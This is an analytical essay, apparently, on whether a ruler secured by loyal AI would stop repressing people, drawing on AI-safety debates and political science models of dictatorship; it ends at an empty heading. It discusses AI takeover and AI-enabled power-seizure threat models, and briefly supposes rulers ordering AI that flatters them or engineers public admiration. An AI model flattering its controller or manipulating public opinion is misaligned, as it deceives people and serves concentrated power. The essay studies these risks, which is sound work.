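# Would rulers made secure by loyal AI stop repressing people?

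## The argument that a secure ruler would have no reason to be cruel

Repression is a state's use or threat of coercion against people in its territory. It ranges from censorship and arrest to torture and killing, and autocrats have long relied on it. Totalitarian regimes killed more than 100 million people in the twentieth century, according to *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum. Much of this violence had an obvious use. Rulers jail critics to stop them organising and shoot generals to prevent coups. These motives are instrumental, meaning that the harm helps the ruler get something else he wants, such as staying in power. Rulers can also have non-instrumental motives, which lead them to harm people for its own sake, out of revenge, enjoyment or the belief that the victims deserve it.

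In practice the two kinds of motive are mixed, and for most of history there was little need to separate them, because no ruler was safe enough to rule without using fear. Advanced AI might change that. Every ruler so far has needed soldiers, police and officials, any of whom could refuse an order, desert or join a plot. A ruler with loyal AI, meaning AI systems that carry out his orders in place of all those people, would need nobody's consent. Some writers on AI draw a hopeful conclusion from this, known here as the relaxation claim, that a ruler whom nobody could overthrow would repress much less because the instrumental motives would be gone.

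Developers may find it easier to build powerful AI that follows its controller's instructions than powerful AI with good values of its own. If so, one person or a small group could end up with more power than any government has had, and everyone else would have to live with whatever those people turned out to want. Someone who accepts the relaxation claim can consider this tolerable, perhaps even better than a world of several rivals with equally dangerous machines, while someone who rejects it will see an inescapable tyranny.

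### The premises

Nobody has set the argument out formally, but its parts are easy to pull apart.

1. Most cruelty by past rulers served control or extraction: it frightened people into obedience, or it took their labour, land and goods.
2. Loyal AI removes both needs, since machines do the guarding and the working.
3. The ruler knows this and believes it.
4. His non-instrumental motives for harming people are weak, at any rate weaker than his goodwill.
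5. Generosity costs him almost nothing.

The premises about past cruelty and about loyal AI only remove reasons to do harm. By themselves they would leave a ruler indifferent, and an indifferent ruler might let people starve without ever attacking them. For the population to live well, the ruler also needs some goodwill, and providing for people has to cost so little that even a ruler with only a little goodwill would pay for it.

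People most often leave out the premise that the ruler believes he is secure. Actual security depends on how likely he is to be overthrown, and perceived security depends on how likely he thinks that is. His fear comes from a lack of perceived security. A ruler who doesn't trust his perfect guard has the same reasons to strike at suspects as a ruler with no guard.

Habryka (2026), in *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, gives one of the plainest statements of the argument. CEV stands for coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what a person would want if he knew more, thought longer and were wiser. Habryka takes from *The Dictator's Handbook*, a popular political science book on how leaders survive, the view that a ruler who depends on a small coalition has to pay off cronies, crush rivals and keep the public down, whatever he would personally prefer. So giving today's Putin more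 power is different from freeing him of the need to work at staying in power. Habryka doubts that Putin enjoys faking elections or disposing of disloyal generals. Putin probably does love being adored, but that doesn't require his admirers to suffer.

Habryka's main claim, though, is only that a future shaped by Putin's considered wishes would be better than an empty universe or one run on inhuman values. He grants that such a ruler might keep thousands of personal enemies in torment, but argues that this would be small compared with the good in the rest of the universe. His answer to whether a secure ruler would stop torturing people is therefore much less comforting than his title suggests.

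### How good would a secure ruler become?

Seth Herd, who writes on AI alignment, made the most ambitious version of this argument in a 2026 written debate with a pseudonymous opponent, cousin_it. They exchanged drafts privately for about ten rounds over a month, each revising in response to the other, and still disagreed when they stopped. Herd argues that "secure power probably purifies". He imagines one person in control of a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, with no rival system anywhere.

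Herd doesn't deny that power and bad behaviour have gone together, but he thinks people have misread the cause. In his view, gaining power has nearly always meant more competition for it, and competition makes people worse. Many monarchs, perhaps especially the worst, faced death and torture for themselves and their families if they lost power. Herd thinks circumstances shape people's conduct, and over time their character, more than most of us suppose, so he expects a ruler whom nothing can threaten to behave better and then slowly become better. By "purify" he means that the ruler's beliefs and values will grow more coherent, which is good if they already lean towards other people's welfare and very bad if they lean the other way.

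Herd's argument relies heavily on rulers getting honest advice. Courtiers flatter rulers because they gain from it, and rulers act on what they hear. Herd's example is the "Ryazan miracle", in which a regional party chief assured Khrushchev that he could triple meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that he crippled it for years. Herd thinks famines from bad management killed perhaps ten times as many people under dictatorships as malice did, depending on how one counts deaths that a ruler didn't want but could live with. A superintelligent adviser would end such disasters. But it would do so even for a ruler who was still frightened and cruel, so this makes Herd's overall forecast more optimistic without bearing on whether secure rulers would stop repressing people.

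If one powerful person gains control of superintelligence and keeps it for as long as they like, Herd puts the probability of a good or very good outcome at 90 to 99 percent, with a substantial share of that on near-optimal ones. He gives 1 to 10 percent to very bad outcomes, in which the person has more sadism than empathy and never changes for the better. He counts an outcome as good if the people living in it, and many of the most thoughtful people alive today, would approve of it. He allows for a rough transition and a fair amount of vanity, such as perhaps a thousand years of compulsory festivals in the ruler's honour.

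A comment under *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad*, a 2026 reply to Habryka, spells out similar reasoning for such figures. The commenter guesses that about 1 percent of people have more sadism than empathy once they face no pressure, and that the figure for a likely ruler might be 10 percent because psychopaths seek and find power more often than others do. Neither number is based on measurement. Herd also calls his own guesses unreliable and says he found almost no other close analysis of the question. He treats a one-in-ten chance of permanent horror as a serious risk and would rather nobody built such systems until people understand them better. He prefers a single ruler only to a world in which many people command AI able to invent new weapons.

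Herd's historical evidence is even weaker. His main example is late Russian serfdom, when nobles lived off their serfs' labour and freeing the serfs would have ruined most noble families. He thinks the nobles were selfish but seldom sadistic, and that some of the worst abuse came when landowners facing bankruptcy demanded more from their serfs to save themselves. On this reading, most of the suffering would have ended if the nobles had neither needed the labour nor feared ruin. Herd admits that everything he knows about the period came from asking two AI models.

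Even if Herd is right about the history, it poses a problem for his argument. He concedes that nobles would have given up fairly little comfort by lowering taxes and demanding less forced labour, yet most of them didn't bother. They cared about their serfs, but too little to make even a modest sacrifice. His argument therefore requires that generosity take almost nothing from the ruler, including attention and status as well as material goods. Herd thinks this would be so, because the ruler need only tell his machines to make everyone rich, and one person can enjoy only so many galaxies alone. But a noble who liked being above his serfs would have lost some of that superiority if they became rich, and no amount of machinery could make up for the loss.

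### Motives that security leaves in place

Cousin_it rejects a common hopeful argument, that the powerful will have at least some charitable impulse and that even 1 percent of their wealth would keep everyone else in comfort. In an earlier exchange, he wrote that charity "isn't the only nonzero urge that powerful people have," and that they also like to lord it over others. He expects the urge to dominate to show more than the charitable one where the gap in power is enormous, so that some of the powerless would live in pleasant zones under a kind patron and many others under someone less kind.

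Cousin_it's best historical evidence is that Leopold II of Belgium treated Belgians well and the people of the Congo horribly in the same years. His temperament and worries were the same in both cases, so cousin_it infers that what differed was how much power he held over each population. Herd's answer is that Leopold wanted rubber, and a ruler with superintelligence won't need to work anyone to death for it. The Congolese were both powerless and profitable, so the case doesn't show which explanation is right. Cousin_it also cites the Native Americans, whose labour the early United States didn't need, but settlers wanted their land, which again fits Herd's account. Cousin_it does show that people can take little comfort in a ruler not needing them, because a ruler with resources to spare may prefer to spend them on new creatures made to his taste.

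Cruelty can also come from people who mean well. Cousin_it's secure ruler might be devout or have a theory of how people ought to live, and nothing would stop him from imposing his beliefs. Cousin_it's examples are conversion therapy for gay people and the Soviet project of creating a new kind of man. Herd replies that a wise adviser would talk the ruler out of such things over the years, since most people would ask their superintelligence whether the critics had a point. Cousin_it thinks no ruler would accept such an adviser, because rulers have always wanted yes-men and will order a yes-man AI. Herd partly agrees in a footnote, saying that people tend to avoid those who raise painful questions and may explicitly tell their AI to flatter them.

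*Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* guesses that somewhere between 5 and 50 percent of people would still hurt others for non-strategic reasons "even after feeling perfectly secure in their godlike powers". A commenter objects that this combines two very different groups: people who would take revenge on particular enemies and otherwise leave the world alone, and people who want suffering on a large scale. The commenter doubts that even the first group reaches 50 percent and puts the second below 5 percent, so the two sides' guesses overlap. They also disagree about what counts as failure, since one writer would apply that word to a world with a few thousand people in private dungeons and billions in comfort, while the other would consider it a pretty good result.

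Another dispute concerns who gets to the top. According to the reply, cruel people are likely to do well in the struggle for power, because anyone climbing must repeatedly choose between hurting someone and losing ground. But this shows only that the climb rewards a willingness to hurt people. A man who will hurt people when it helps him need not enjoy it, and one who enjoys it may waste effort on victims who don't matter and make enemies he could have avoided. Habryka argues that high office selects mostly for competence (he guesses that Putin is no higher than about the 90th percentile for evil). The relaxation claim can hold for a ruthless ruler, but not for one who has come to like what ruthlessness once got him, and a commenter on Habryka's essay thinks such people are not rare.

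Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, weighs the same considerations in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), but to judge whether people should fear a human who uses AI to seize the world more than an AI that seizes it for itself. He makes the relaxation claim in a single bullet point. Bad people are often bad "for instrumental reasons", and someone who already leads the world and has material abundance has less cause to mistreat anyone, so he might act more morally after cementing his power. But Davidson also argues that a person who would attempt a takeover is probably self-obsessed and high in the "dark triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. He adds that humans do plainly evil things out of sadism and revenge, while an AI with strange values would have neither motive, and trainers would try not to instil them. He also says that humans make large,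 stupid mistakes, though one who took AI advice could avoid them.

In *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, which he describes as a rough research note, Davidson leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one. The comparison is shaky because an AI takeover would mean that the AI's training had failed in at least one important way, and nobody knows what else would have failed with it. At least one reader in the LessWrong discussion of the note considered the same reasons and concluded that the human would probably be better. Davidson's view matters for the relaxation claim because he treats the loss of instrumental motives for cruelty as a real consideration and is still more worried about the human.

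Neither Herd nor Davidson fully answers an objection raised in that discussion, that security also removes instrumental reasons for kindness. One participant points out that most conquerors had practical reasons to get along with somebody. Hitler murdered millions but looked after his inner circle, probably because he couldn't govern without their cooperation. The participant finds it plausible that he would have killed more than 95 percent of humanity if he could have replaced anyone on Earth with something he preferred. Another participant answers that once people are fed and safe, their wants are mostly about other people, so a ruler would want to keep some around. However, he might want them either to love him or to cower before him.

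### Threats from insiders and from crowds

A ruler can be secure against an elite threat, the danger that officers, ministers or other insiders will remove him, or against a mass threat, the danger of popular revolt. He uses purges and informers in the military against insiders, and censorship, mass arrests and troops against crowds.

Insiders have been a much greater danger to dictators than the public has. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups removed 205 of them, a little over two thirds. Popular uprisings removed about a tenth, and about another tenth stepped down under public pressure for democracy. Assassins and foreign armies removed the rest.

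Other tallies differ in size because scholars disagree about what counts as a coup and who counts as a leader. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a dissertation on coups, cites two of them. The Archigos dataset of world leaders records about 145 irregular exits between 1945 and 2015, more than half of them caused by coups. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne's list of coups has 245 removals between 1950 and 2024, which is more than all the irregular exits in Archigos. Coups are still the majority in both datasets that give a total.

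Since the Cold War, the balance of threats to autocrats has shifted from coups toward mass revolts. Military rulers are the most exposed to coups, and Lawfare's *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies* reports that military regimes fell from 38 percent of autocracies between 1940 and 1990 to under 10 percent by the time it was written. From 2010 to 2012, a quarter of the autocrats who left office did so amid a mass revolt, according to a count by Kendall-Taylor and Frantz cited in *The Extent of Military Involvement in Nonviolent, Civilian Revolts and Their Aftermath*. That period included the Arab Spring, so the share is probably not typical.

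More importantly for this argument, the same article finds that protest campaigns do bring down regimes, but in most cases only if the military permits it. An army of machines that never stood aside would therefore reduce the threat of revolt as well as the threat of coups. AI makes the relaxation claim worth discussing because earlier rulers who wanted protection from the crowd had to arm the people best placed to overthrow them.

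Security might end only some kinds of repression. A ruler who purged his officers because he feared them can leave them in peace once they command nothing, but his censorship and camps may have had another purpose, so they might continue.

### Two meanings of "relax"

People who predict that a secure ruler would relax can mean that he would use less violence or that he would allow more freedom. The two are easy to confuse because the most violent regimes of the twentieth century were also the least free. *Stable totalitarianism* distinguishes totalitarian regimes by the complete subservience they enforce. Killing was one way to achieve that, but it need not be the only one. A ruler whose population cannot resist has few occasions for violence, so the prisons could be half empty even though no one can publish a criticism, leave the country or change who governs.

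The premises of the relaxation claim support a prediction of less violence much better than a prediction of more freedom. Violence is harmful and unpleasant for nearly everyone involved, so a ruler who gains nothing from it has some reason to stop. Control by loyal machines takes little effort and remains useful to him. Nobody can threaten the ruler as long as nobody else builds a comparable AI, and he would presumably want to watch for that indefinitely, so he would have at least one instrumental motive for surveillance even if he had no other enemies. Herd himself expects that controlling dangerous technology in a world of widely shared AI would require fine-grained monitoring of computing and manufacturing. A sole ruler who wanted to remain one would have much the same task.

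Herd also predicts freedom. He thinks a basically good person would allow free speech and free thought, because controlling what others think is so obviously evil. That prediction rests entirely on the ruler's character. The argument that security removes a ruler's motives for cruelty doesn't support it. Herd's own list of risks includes a ruler who wants to be adored, one who erases cultures and one who blocks moral progress, and all of these could occur without the police ever hitting anyone. One of his readers objected that plenty of people are physically safe and still worry about what others think of them, so a dictator might well use his power to manage opinion. Herd replied that producing good results is the simplest way to be liked. He also noted that a ruler could have his AI engineer everyone's admiration directly, and thought this needn't do much harm, though anyone who cares about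 liberty will count it as harm.

### What each side predicts

No one can observe a ruler with loyal AI, but we can test the relaxation claim against past rulers because security comes in degrees. If the claim is right, a ruler whose aims stay the same should repress people less as he becomes more secure. Comparing different rulers could mislead us, since a mild successor may differ in character from the brutal founder he replaced. A change in aims could also mislead us. If a ruler defeats his rivals and then sets out to remake the countryside by force, a rise in killing might reflect the new project rather than his greater security.

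On cousin_it's account, by contrast, people should fare worse as a ruler gains power over them, whether or not he is afraid, because their treatment depends on the gap in power. Those who stress pragmatic restraint would expect him to start treating people worse once he no longer needs their cooperation. *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* suggests that the answer would vary by ruler, with some becoming less repressive and others staying the same or getting worse.

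Only one commenter in these exchanges looked directly at the evidence, by informally surveying hereditary rulers who lived without much pressure. He thought about half of them turned out to be pretty good, while the rest fell under the control of the nobles around them and neglected the commoners. Another commenter asked whether the story about the nobles might be propaganda, since subjects like to believe that the king is just and his advisers are to blame. In any case, half is well short of 90 percent, though none of those kings had a superintelligence to advise them.

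Such evidence needs careful reading. A country may be quiet because everyone remembers the last massacre, and since repression includes the threat of coercion, a fall in arrests there doesn't show that repression has eased. Security and repression also cause each other, so a ruler may be safe in his tenth year because of the people he killed in his first. And a ruler whom nobody could in fact overthrow, but who still fears plots, keeps all his instrumental motives for repression. If he goes on killing, he doesn't refute the claim that people who feel secure stop, but he makes it a poor guide to what rulers with loyal AI would do, unless the AI can also make them feel secure.

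## Formal models of how much a ruler represses

In a formal model of dictatorship, the modeller specifies what a ruler wants, what he can do and what he gives up by taking each action, then works out his best choice. We can use such a model to examine the relaxation claim by setting the danger of overthrow to zero and seeing whether repression falls. It falls in some models but stays the same or even rises in others, mostly because modellers make different assumptions about what the ruler wants.

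### Rulers who want enough power and rulers who want more

In *The Tinpot and the Totalitarian* (1990), the economist Ronald Wintrobe compared two extreme kinds of dictator. The "tinpot" wants to stay in office as cheaply as he can, so that he can enjoy his palaces, Mercedes-Benzes and Swiss bank accounts. The "totalitarian" wants as much power over the population as he can get. Wintrobe's 1998 chapter of the same name traces the distinction to Jeane Kirkpatrick's work on dictatorships. Its tinpots include Ferdinand Marcos and the Shah of Iran, and its totalitarians include the Nazi and Communist regimes.

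Both kinds of ruler get power from loyalty and from repression. In *Purge to succeed* (Times Higher Education, 1999), a review of Wintrobe's book, Peter Howlett explained that loyalty changes slowly, so in the short run a ruler can adjust only repression. Suppose a tinpot needs 10 units of power to keep his job, and loyalty and repression simply add up. If loyalty gives him 4 units, he needs 6 from repression. If the economy improves and loyalty rises to 7, he cuts repression to 3, because he would rather spend the money on himself. In a slump, loyalty falls and he has to repress more. Wintrobe thinks the Shah made the classic tinpot's mistake by relaxing repression as the economy got worse.

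Loyal AI gives a tinpot 10 units of power that don't depend on how anyone feels about him, so he no longer needs repression and stops using it. This is the relaxation claim, and for this type of ruler it follows from the arithmetic.

A totalitarian ruler always wants more power, so the example needs something to stop him from adding repression forever. He plausibly stops because repression uses up goodwill and takes loyal people to carry out. The example therefore assumes that power is loyalty multiplied by repression, and that each unit of repression destroys one unit of loyalty. (The rule and the numbers are illustrative and aren't Wintrobe's.) The table shows what each ruler does when the people's initial goodwill rises from 8 to 10.

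| Initial goodwill | Ruler | Repression | Loyalty left | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Tinpot who needs 16 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 8 | Totalitarian | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 10 | Tinpot who needs 16 | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| 10 | Totalitarian | 5 | 5 | 25 |

The two rulers look the same in the bad year, but in the good year the tinpot halves his repression, while the totalitarian increases his because he can now repress people more before he runs short of loyalty. Wintrobe (2001) later summarised his work in *How to understand, and deal with dictatorship*, where he added two more types of ruler and found the same split. When the economy improves, tinpots and "timocrats" (an idealised kind of ruler) repress less, while totalitarians and "tyrants" repress more.

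A ruler who wants as much power as possible will also repress people past the point that wins him the most loyalty. Mark Harrison (2005) explains in *Stalin and Our Times* that more repression at that point still frightens those who aren't loyal, so the ruler accepts that he will punish some of his own supporters. Molotov, Stalin's long-serving colleague, defended the purges in this way: "so what if one or two extra heads were chopped off".

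A desire for maximum power can lead a ruler to repress more, but it doesn't have to. The economist Bart Capéau extended the model to a dictator who lives off a single export crop and buys the growers' loyalty through the price he pays them. Such a ruler may count as benevolent, tyrannical or totalitarian, depending on how he responds to changes in the world price.

The totalitarian in the table stopped at 5 units of repression because any more would have lost him too much of the loyalty he needed. Loyal AI would remove that limit, because machines carry out orders however much the public hates him. In support of the relaxation claim, a ruler with complete control who wants only obedience has nothing to gain by hurting people who already obey. But Kirkpatrick's totalitarians intervene in people's lives to pursue some utopian goal, and making such a ruler's office safe doesn't bring that goal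 any closer.

### The dictator's dilemma

Even a tinpot has to know how much loyalty he has before he can decide how much repression he needs. Wintrobe pointed out that the more people fear a ruler, the less willing they are to say anything that might displease him, so he can't tell who is truly loyal. Wintrobe called this the dictator's dilemma, and concluded that the more power a dictator has, "the more reason he or she has to be afraid."

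*Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues 2024) opens with the fall of the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceauşescu. In late 1989 he stepped onto a balcony in Bucharest expecting the applause he had received there before, but the crowd jeered, and within four days he and his wife were dead. The paper then models the problem he faced. A ruler and an opposition both watch how the public behaves, and neither knows whether the ruler is popular. A popular ruler always gets cheers, and an unpopular one gets them more often the more repressive his regime is. The ruler then decides whether to call out his security forces, which always saves him but at some loss to himself, and the opposition decides whether to challenge him. A challenge succeeds only if the ruler is unpopular and hasn't called out his forces.

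Suppose everyone initially thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the ruler is popular. In a mild regime, where crowds cheer an unpopular ruler one time in ten, hearing cheers raises that chance to 81 percent, and an opposition with something to lose will probably leave him alone. In a harsh regime, where crowds cheer an unpopular ruler eight times in ten, the same cheers raise it only to 35 percent. The ruler can call out his forces against a threat that may not exist, or he can gamble, as Ceauşescu did.

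But repression also makes it cheaper to call out the forces, since the men are already armed and on the payroll. In the model's most repressive regimes, the ruler calls them out every time and always survives. So a more repressive ruler need not be less secure, contrary to what Wintrobe thought.

A ruler could deploy an army of loyal machines at almost no cost. He could then be safe without knowing what anybody thought of him. But he would keep the machines deployed permanently, because in this model he gains nothing from withdrawing them except the money he saves. People would live under a constant threat of force even if the machines never attacked anyone.

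Wintrobe argues that because a dictator never knows how much support he has, repression alone isn't enough, and he has to win some real loyalty as well. He usually does this by giving people something, so the dilemma benefits some of his subjects. A ruler with loyal AI wouldn't need to win people's loyalty this way.

### Why a reputation for cruelty helps

Harrison's essay on Stalin explains some cruelty that looks pointless. A dictator controls his officials by threatening them, but he loses something each time he carries out a threat. If he jails a man, he has to pay the guards and he loses the man's work. Suppose the total loss is 5 units. An official who steals 4 units can expect a rational ruler to let him get away with it. If people believe that the ruler enjoys punishing them no matter what he loses, the official can't count on this and is less likely to steal. The ruler gets more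 obedience and may even have to punish fewer people.

Capriciousness also helps protect a ruler from manipulation. Rulers decide on the basis of what their subordinates tell them, and a subordinate who knows how the ruler will react can slant his reports to get the decision he wants. This is harder to do if the ruler distrusts his closest colleagues and sometimes reacts irrationally. Harrison admits that such a ruler will adopt some policies that work against his own aims. Stalin kept repressive policies in the grain and labour markets after they had proved useless or harmful, and Harrison suggests that he may have done so to protect his reputation for never giving way.

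Much of this would no longer apply if the ruler's agents were machines that didn't steal and reported honestly, because he wouldn't need to frighten them or keep them guessing. But he might still want to frighten the rest of the population, for example to stop anyone from building a rival AI. And if jailing someone leaves the ruler worse off by 0.1 units instead of 5, he doesn't need to seem mad, but he now gains by punishing offences that he would once have ignored. Perhaps few people would offend if they knew he would certainly catch them, but they would also have very little freedom.

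Harrison thinks instinct leads many people who want to dominate others to do what calculation would recommend, and he doesn't think Stalin actually made the calculations. He also thinks the struggle for power eliminates those who lack "the necessary instincts and tastes". A ruler who is cruel by taste has no reason to stop when cruelty no longer helps him hold power.

### Why a secure ruler might take less

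Mancur Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) gives the best-known argument that security makes rulers behave better, though it is about theft more than violence. Olson compares rulers to bandits. A roving bandit takes everything he can carry because someone else will rob the place next, which leaves people with no reason to produce anything. A bandit who settles down and keeps other thieves out can take a share every year, and he gets more if his subjects are productive. He therefore has what Olson called an "encompassing interest" in the territory, and he provides order and other public goods.

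The argument depends on how long the ruler expects to last. Suppose a farm is worth 100 units and pays 8 a year in tax. A ruler who expects to fall in five years would collect only 40 in tax, so he gains more by seizing the farm. If he expects to rule for thirty years, he would collect 240 (ignoring that later money is worth less to him), so he leaves the farmer alone. On this view, some of the worst plunder comes from rulers who feel insecure.

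However, AcaWiki's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, a summary of Olson's article, notes that a settled bandit takes a very large share even when his horizon is long. Harrison adds that such a ruler may prefer to build weapons, since he gets only a fraction of what his subjects earn but the full benefit of an army that protects him. In Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), the economist Tyler Cowen objected that Olson treats the bandit as something like a profit-maximising business, and gave Stalin and Mao as counterexamples.

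Olson's bandit protects people because he lives off their work, which is the biggest problem in applying the argument to a ruler with loyal AI. If machines do the work, the ruler doesn't need to rob his subjects, but he also loses nothing if they starve. Security makes him plan further ahead, as Olson's argument requires, but this was good for his subjects only because he depended on their work.

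### Rulers with crimes to answer for

The models described so far ignore the ruler's past. Many rulers cling to power because they fear what will happen to them afterwards, and Larcom, Sarr and Willems (2016) build their model around this fear in *Dictators Walking the Mogadishu Line*. Each year the ruler divides a budget between his own enjoyment and repression. Both anger people and add to a "stock of wrongdoings", which shrinks a little each year as people forgive or forget. Once the stock passes a certain level, the "Mogadishu line", people begin trying to overthrow him. Repression lowers their chances of success but adds to the stock, and if he falls, they will punish him for whatever remains of it.

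If a ruler adds 2 units of wrongdoing a year and people forget a tenth of the total each year, the total climbs towards 20. He can carry on like this for life if the line is at 25, but he crosses it in the fourteenth year if it is at 15. He doesn't know where the line is, and he can only find out how much he can get away with by trying. After that he may be stuck, because the more wrong he has done, the more he fears losing power and the more repression he will use to keep it.

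The model has two steady states, one with light repression and the other with heavy repression, and the same ruler could end up in either. Larcom and colleagues' main example of a ruler who got worse is Robert Mugabe, who preached reconciliation when he took office in 1980 and later terrorised his opponents. Jonathan Moyo, once his spin doctor, thought that the killing of a rival's supporters in the 1980s partly explained why Mugabe felt he had to stay in office until he died. Moyo was guessing at Mugabe's motives, but he knew him well. Jerry Rawlings of Ghana went the other way, beginning with killings and torture in the early 1980s, then allowing elections and stepping down when his term ended. But he changed under pressure from unrest at home and from foreign governments, not because anyone had made him secure.

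If nobody can overthrow the ruler, his past crimes no longer put him at risk, because in this model he is punished only after he falls. Repression then uses up money without making him safer, so he gives it up at once, whatever he has done. Guaranteed power therefore frees him from the fear of punishment, and the relaxation claim holds, with one exception. Larcom and colleagues include a parameter for how much the ruler enjoys repression for its own sake. If it is above zero, he may keep spending money on repression even though he is secure.

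Fear of punishment also restrains rulers who haven't yet done anything terrible, and guaranteed power would remove that restraint. Larcom and colleagues argue that holding a ruler more accountable can benefit him as well as the public, because it keeps him out of a trap he would later regret entering. They also find that dictators are more likely to fall into this trap when they have more money to divert, such as oil revenue. A ruler whom AI makes rich before it makes him safe would be especially at risk.

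Offering a ruler an amnesty if he leaves is another way to free him from this fear. In *What shall we do with the bad dictator?*, Willems, Larcom and Sarr found that a firmer international commitment to prosecution deters atrocities but also brings worse dictators to power. They also found that foreign governments will still grant amnesties when they would be worse off leaving a dictator in place. A ruler who trusts an amnesty can retire, but one who relies on loyal AI has to keep control of it for the rest of his life to stay safe.

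### A ruler who cannot lose

Other politicians are a danger to a ruler too, and they may kill him if they win. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, model a series of power struggles to explain how repression and bad decisions reinforce each other in what they call a "degenerate autocracy". After each struggle, the winner decides whether to execute the loser. An execution makes a challenge in the next period less likely, since the old rival is dead and a new one may not appear at once. But it also gives the winner a record of killing, which changes how later opponents will treat him.

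In the model, a ruler who has already executed someone always does it again, because his reputation can't get any worse. If a rival who has never executed anyone defeats this ruler, the rival will execute him unless he is likely to die soon anyway, because the ruler would kill the rival if he ever regained power. So a ruler's first execution makes him safer for the moment, but also makes him more likely to be executed if he later loses power.

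What happens to a ruler who loses power also affects whom he trusts. In the model, the ruler relies on an adviser who may be able to see that the regime is in danger and may secretly prefer the opposition. An adviser who lies at the right moment can bring the ruler down and collect a reward. Suppose the regime is in danger half the time, an honest adviser earns 1 unit, and a traitor loses 3 if the ruler survives. An adviser whose information is always right will betray the ruler for any reward above 1. If his information is right 80 percent of the time, he will want more than 2, and at 60 percent more than about 3.7, because he is less sure that the plot will work. Clever advisers are therefore more dangerous, so a ruler who expects to die if he loses power chooses less clever, more loyal ones and makes worse decisions as a result.

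The model always has an equilibrium (a pattern in which nobody gains by acting differently) where every winner executes every loser. Winners who expect their successors to kill them whatever they do have no reason to spare anyone. Under some conditions the model also has a peaceful equilibrium, where losers survive and may return to office. Egorov and Sonin point out that 17 of Mexico's 54 nineteenth-century leaders held office more than once.

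In both equilibria the ruler can lose. Egorov and Sonin don't examine a ruler who can't, but we can do so by setting his chance of losing to zero in their equations. In their model, a ruler spares defeated rivals because he fears being punished for killing them if he loses later. A ruler who will never lose has no such fear, and killing his rivals saves him the trouble of dealing with their challenges. He therefore executes them if defending himself is any burden at all, and is indifferent if it is none. This wouldn't mean mass killing, since the victims are a few rivals at the top, but it is the opposite of what the relaxation claim predicts.

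A very small danger also differs greatly from none, because it can still give a ruler a reason to repress. A ruler who expects to die if he falls might value his position at a million units. Arresting a suspect who adds one chance in a million to the risk of his fall is then worth 1 unit to him. If he would lose 5 units in wages and resentment by using human police, he lets the suspect go. If using machines would lose him only a tenth of a unit, he makes the arrest. Loyal AI would lower both the danger and the losses from each arrest. If the losses fell faster, a ruler who was almost perfectly safe would arrest more people than a frightened one does today. A strong dislike of hurting people would stop him, since machines could not reduce it.

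### The ruler's aims as an assumption

The modeller has to decide before starting whether the ruler dislikes repressing people. Wintrobe defines his two types of ruler by what they want. Egorov and Sonin give their ruler a fixed reward for holding power and nothing for showing mercy. Larcom and colleagues allow for sadism, but they cannot work out from an equation how sadistic Mugabe was. The dispute over the relaxation claim is mostly about how much rulers dislike or enjoy repression, so a model can show what follows from each assumption but not which one is right.

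It is also hard to tell from a cruel ruler's record whether he would stop repressing people if he were secure. A frightened ruler who takes no pleasure in cruelty and a frightened sadist may sign the same death warrants, and their behaviour should differ only when the danger recedes. Harrison defends the assumption that rulers choose rationally by arguing that if people do what they want within their limits, and we still don't understand what they do, we must be missing something. That is a good reason to look for an act's purpose before calling the ruler mad, but finding one doesn't rule out that he also enjoys cruelty.

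## Statistical studies of whether repression follows threat

If rulers repress mainly to stay in power, they should repress more when someone threatens them and less when nobody does. Political scientists have tested this statistically for more than forty years. They have found plenty of evidence that governments repress people who challenge them, but much less evidence that governments stop repressing once the challenge is over.

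### The law of coercive responsiveness

The political scientist Christian Davenport reviewed this research in *State Repression and Political Order* (2007). He named its main finding the law of coercive responsiveness, which holds that governments respond with repression when people protest, strike, riot or take up arms. Davenport considers political conflict by far the most stable influence that researchers have found on how much states repress. Most of the data he reviewed cover all or most of the world's countries, year by year.

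Jacqueline deMeritt explains in *The Strategic Use of State Repression and Political Violence* (2016) that some challenges provoke more repression than others. Davenport found that governments impose more sanctions when dissidents act more often, use a wider variety of tactics or go beyond what their country considers normal protest. Other researchers found stronger responses to violent or well-organised opponents. Some studies found exceptions to this pattern. Sabine Carey compared demonstrations, strikes, riots, guerrilla attacks and revolutions, and found that only guerrilla warfare made repression more likely. Scott Gartner and Patrick Regan found that governments overreacted to small demands and showed more restraint as the demands grew.

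Part of the law's success may come from how scholars define repression. DeMeritt points out that in 1996 Davenport himself defined it as government action "directed against those who challenge existing power relationships". Under that definition, repression can't occur without a challenge. A broader definition, which also covers action against people who have challenged nobody, lets studies test whether it does.

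The law also gives little information about how a ruler behaves when nobody challenges him. Suppose a state jails 500 people for their politics in a quiet year and 800 in a year of protests. Studies of the law estimate the extra 300. The relaxation claim is mostly about the 500, because a ruler with loyal AI would have only quiet years.

### How researchers score repression

Researchers measure repression in two main ways, according to Davenport. Some count events such as arrests, executions and curfews, usually from newspaper reports. Others use reports by human rights organisations and government records, which draw on eyewitnesses, to put each country into a category each year. The category depends on how many people the state harmed, how many methods it used, how lethal these were and how long the effects lasted.

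Newspapers tend to miss small or prolonged events, and they print less about repression when there is a lot of other news. They may therefore cover a massacre but not years of routine detention. Human rights organisations look specifically for abuses and have networks of contacts who report them, but their reports don't cover what the protesters did, so researchers still have to get that from newspapers. If a newspaper didn't report a small protest, the crackdown that followed will look unprovoked in the data.

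Yearly categories are also coarse. A ruler could free a third of his political prisoners without moving his country into a milder category, so a study that uses these scores might miss a modest relaxation.

### Why a quiet country is hard to interpret

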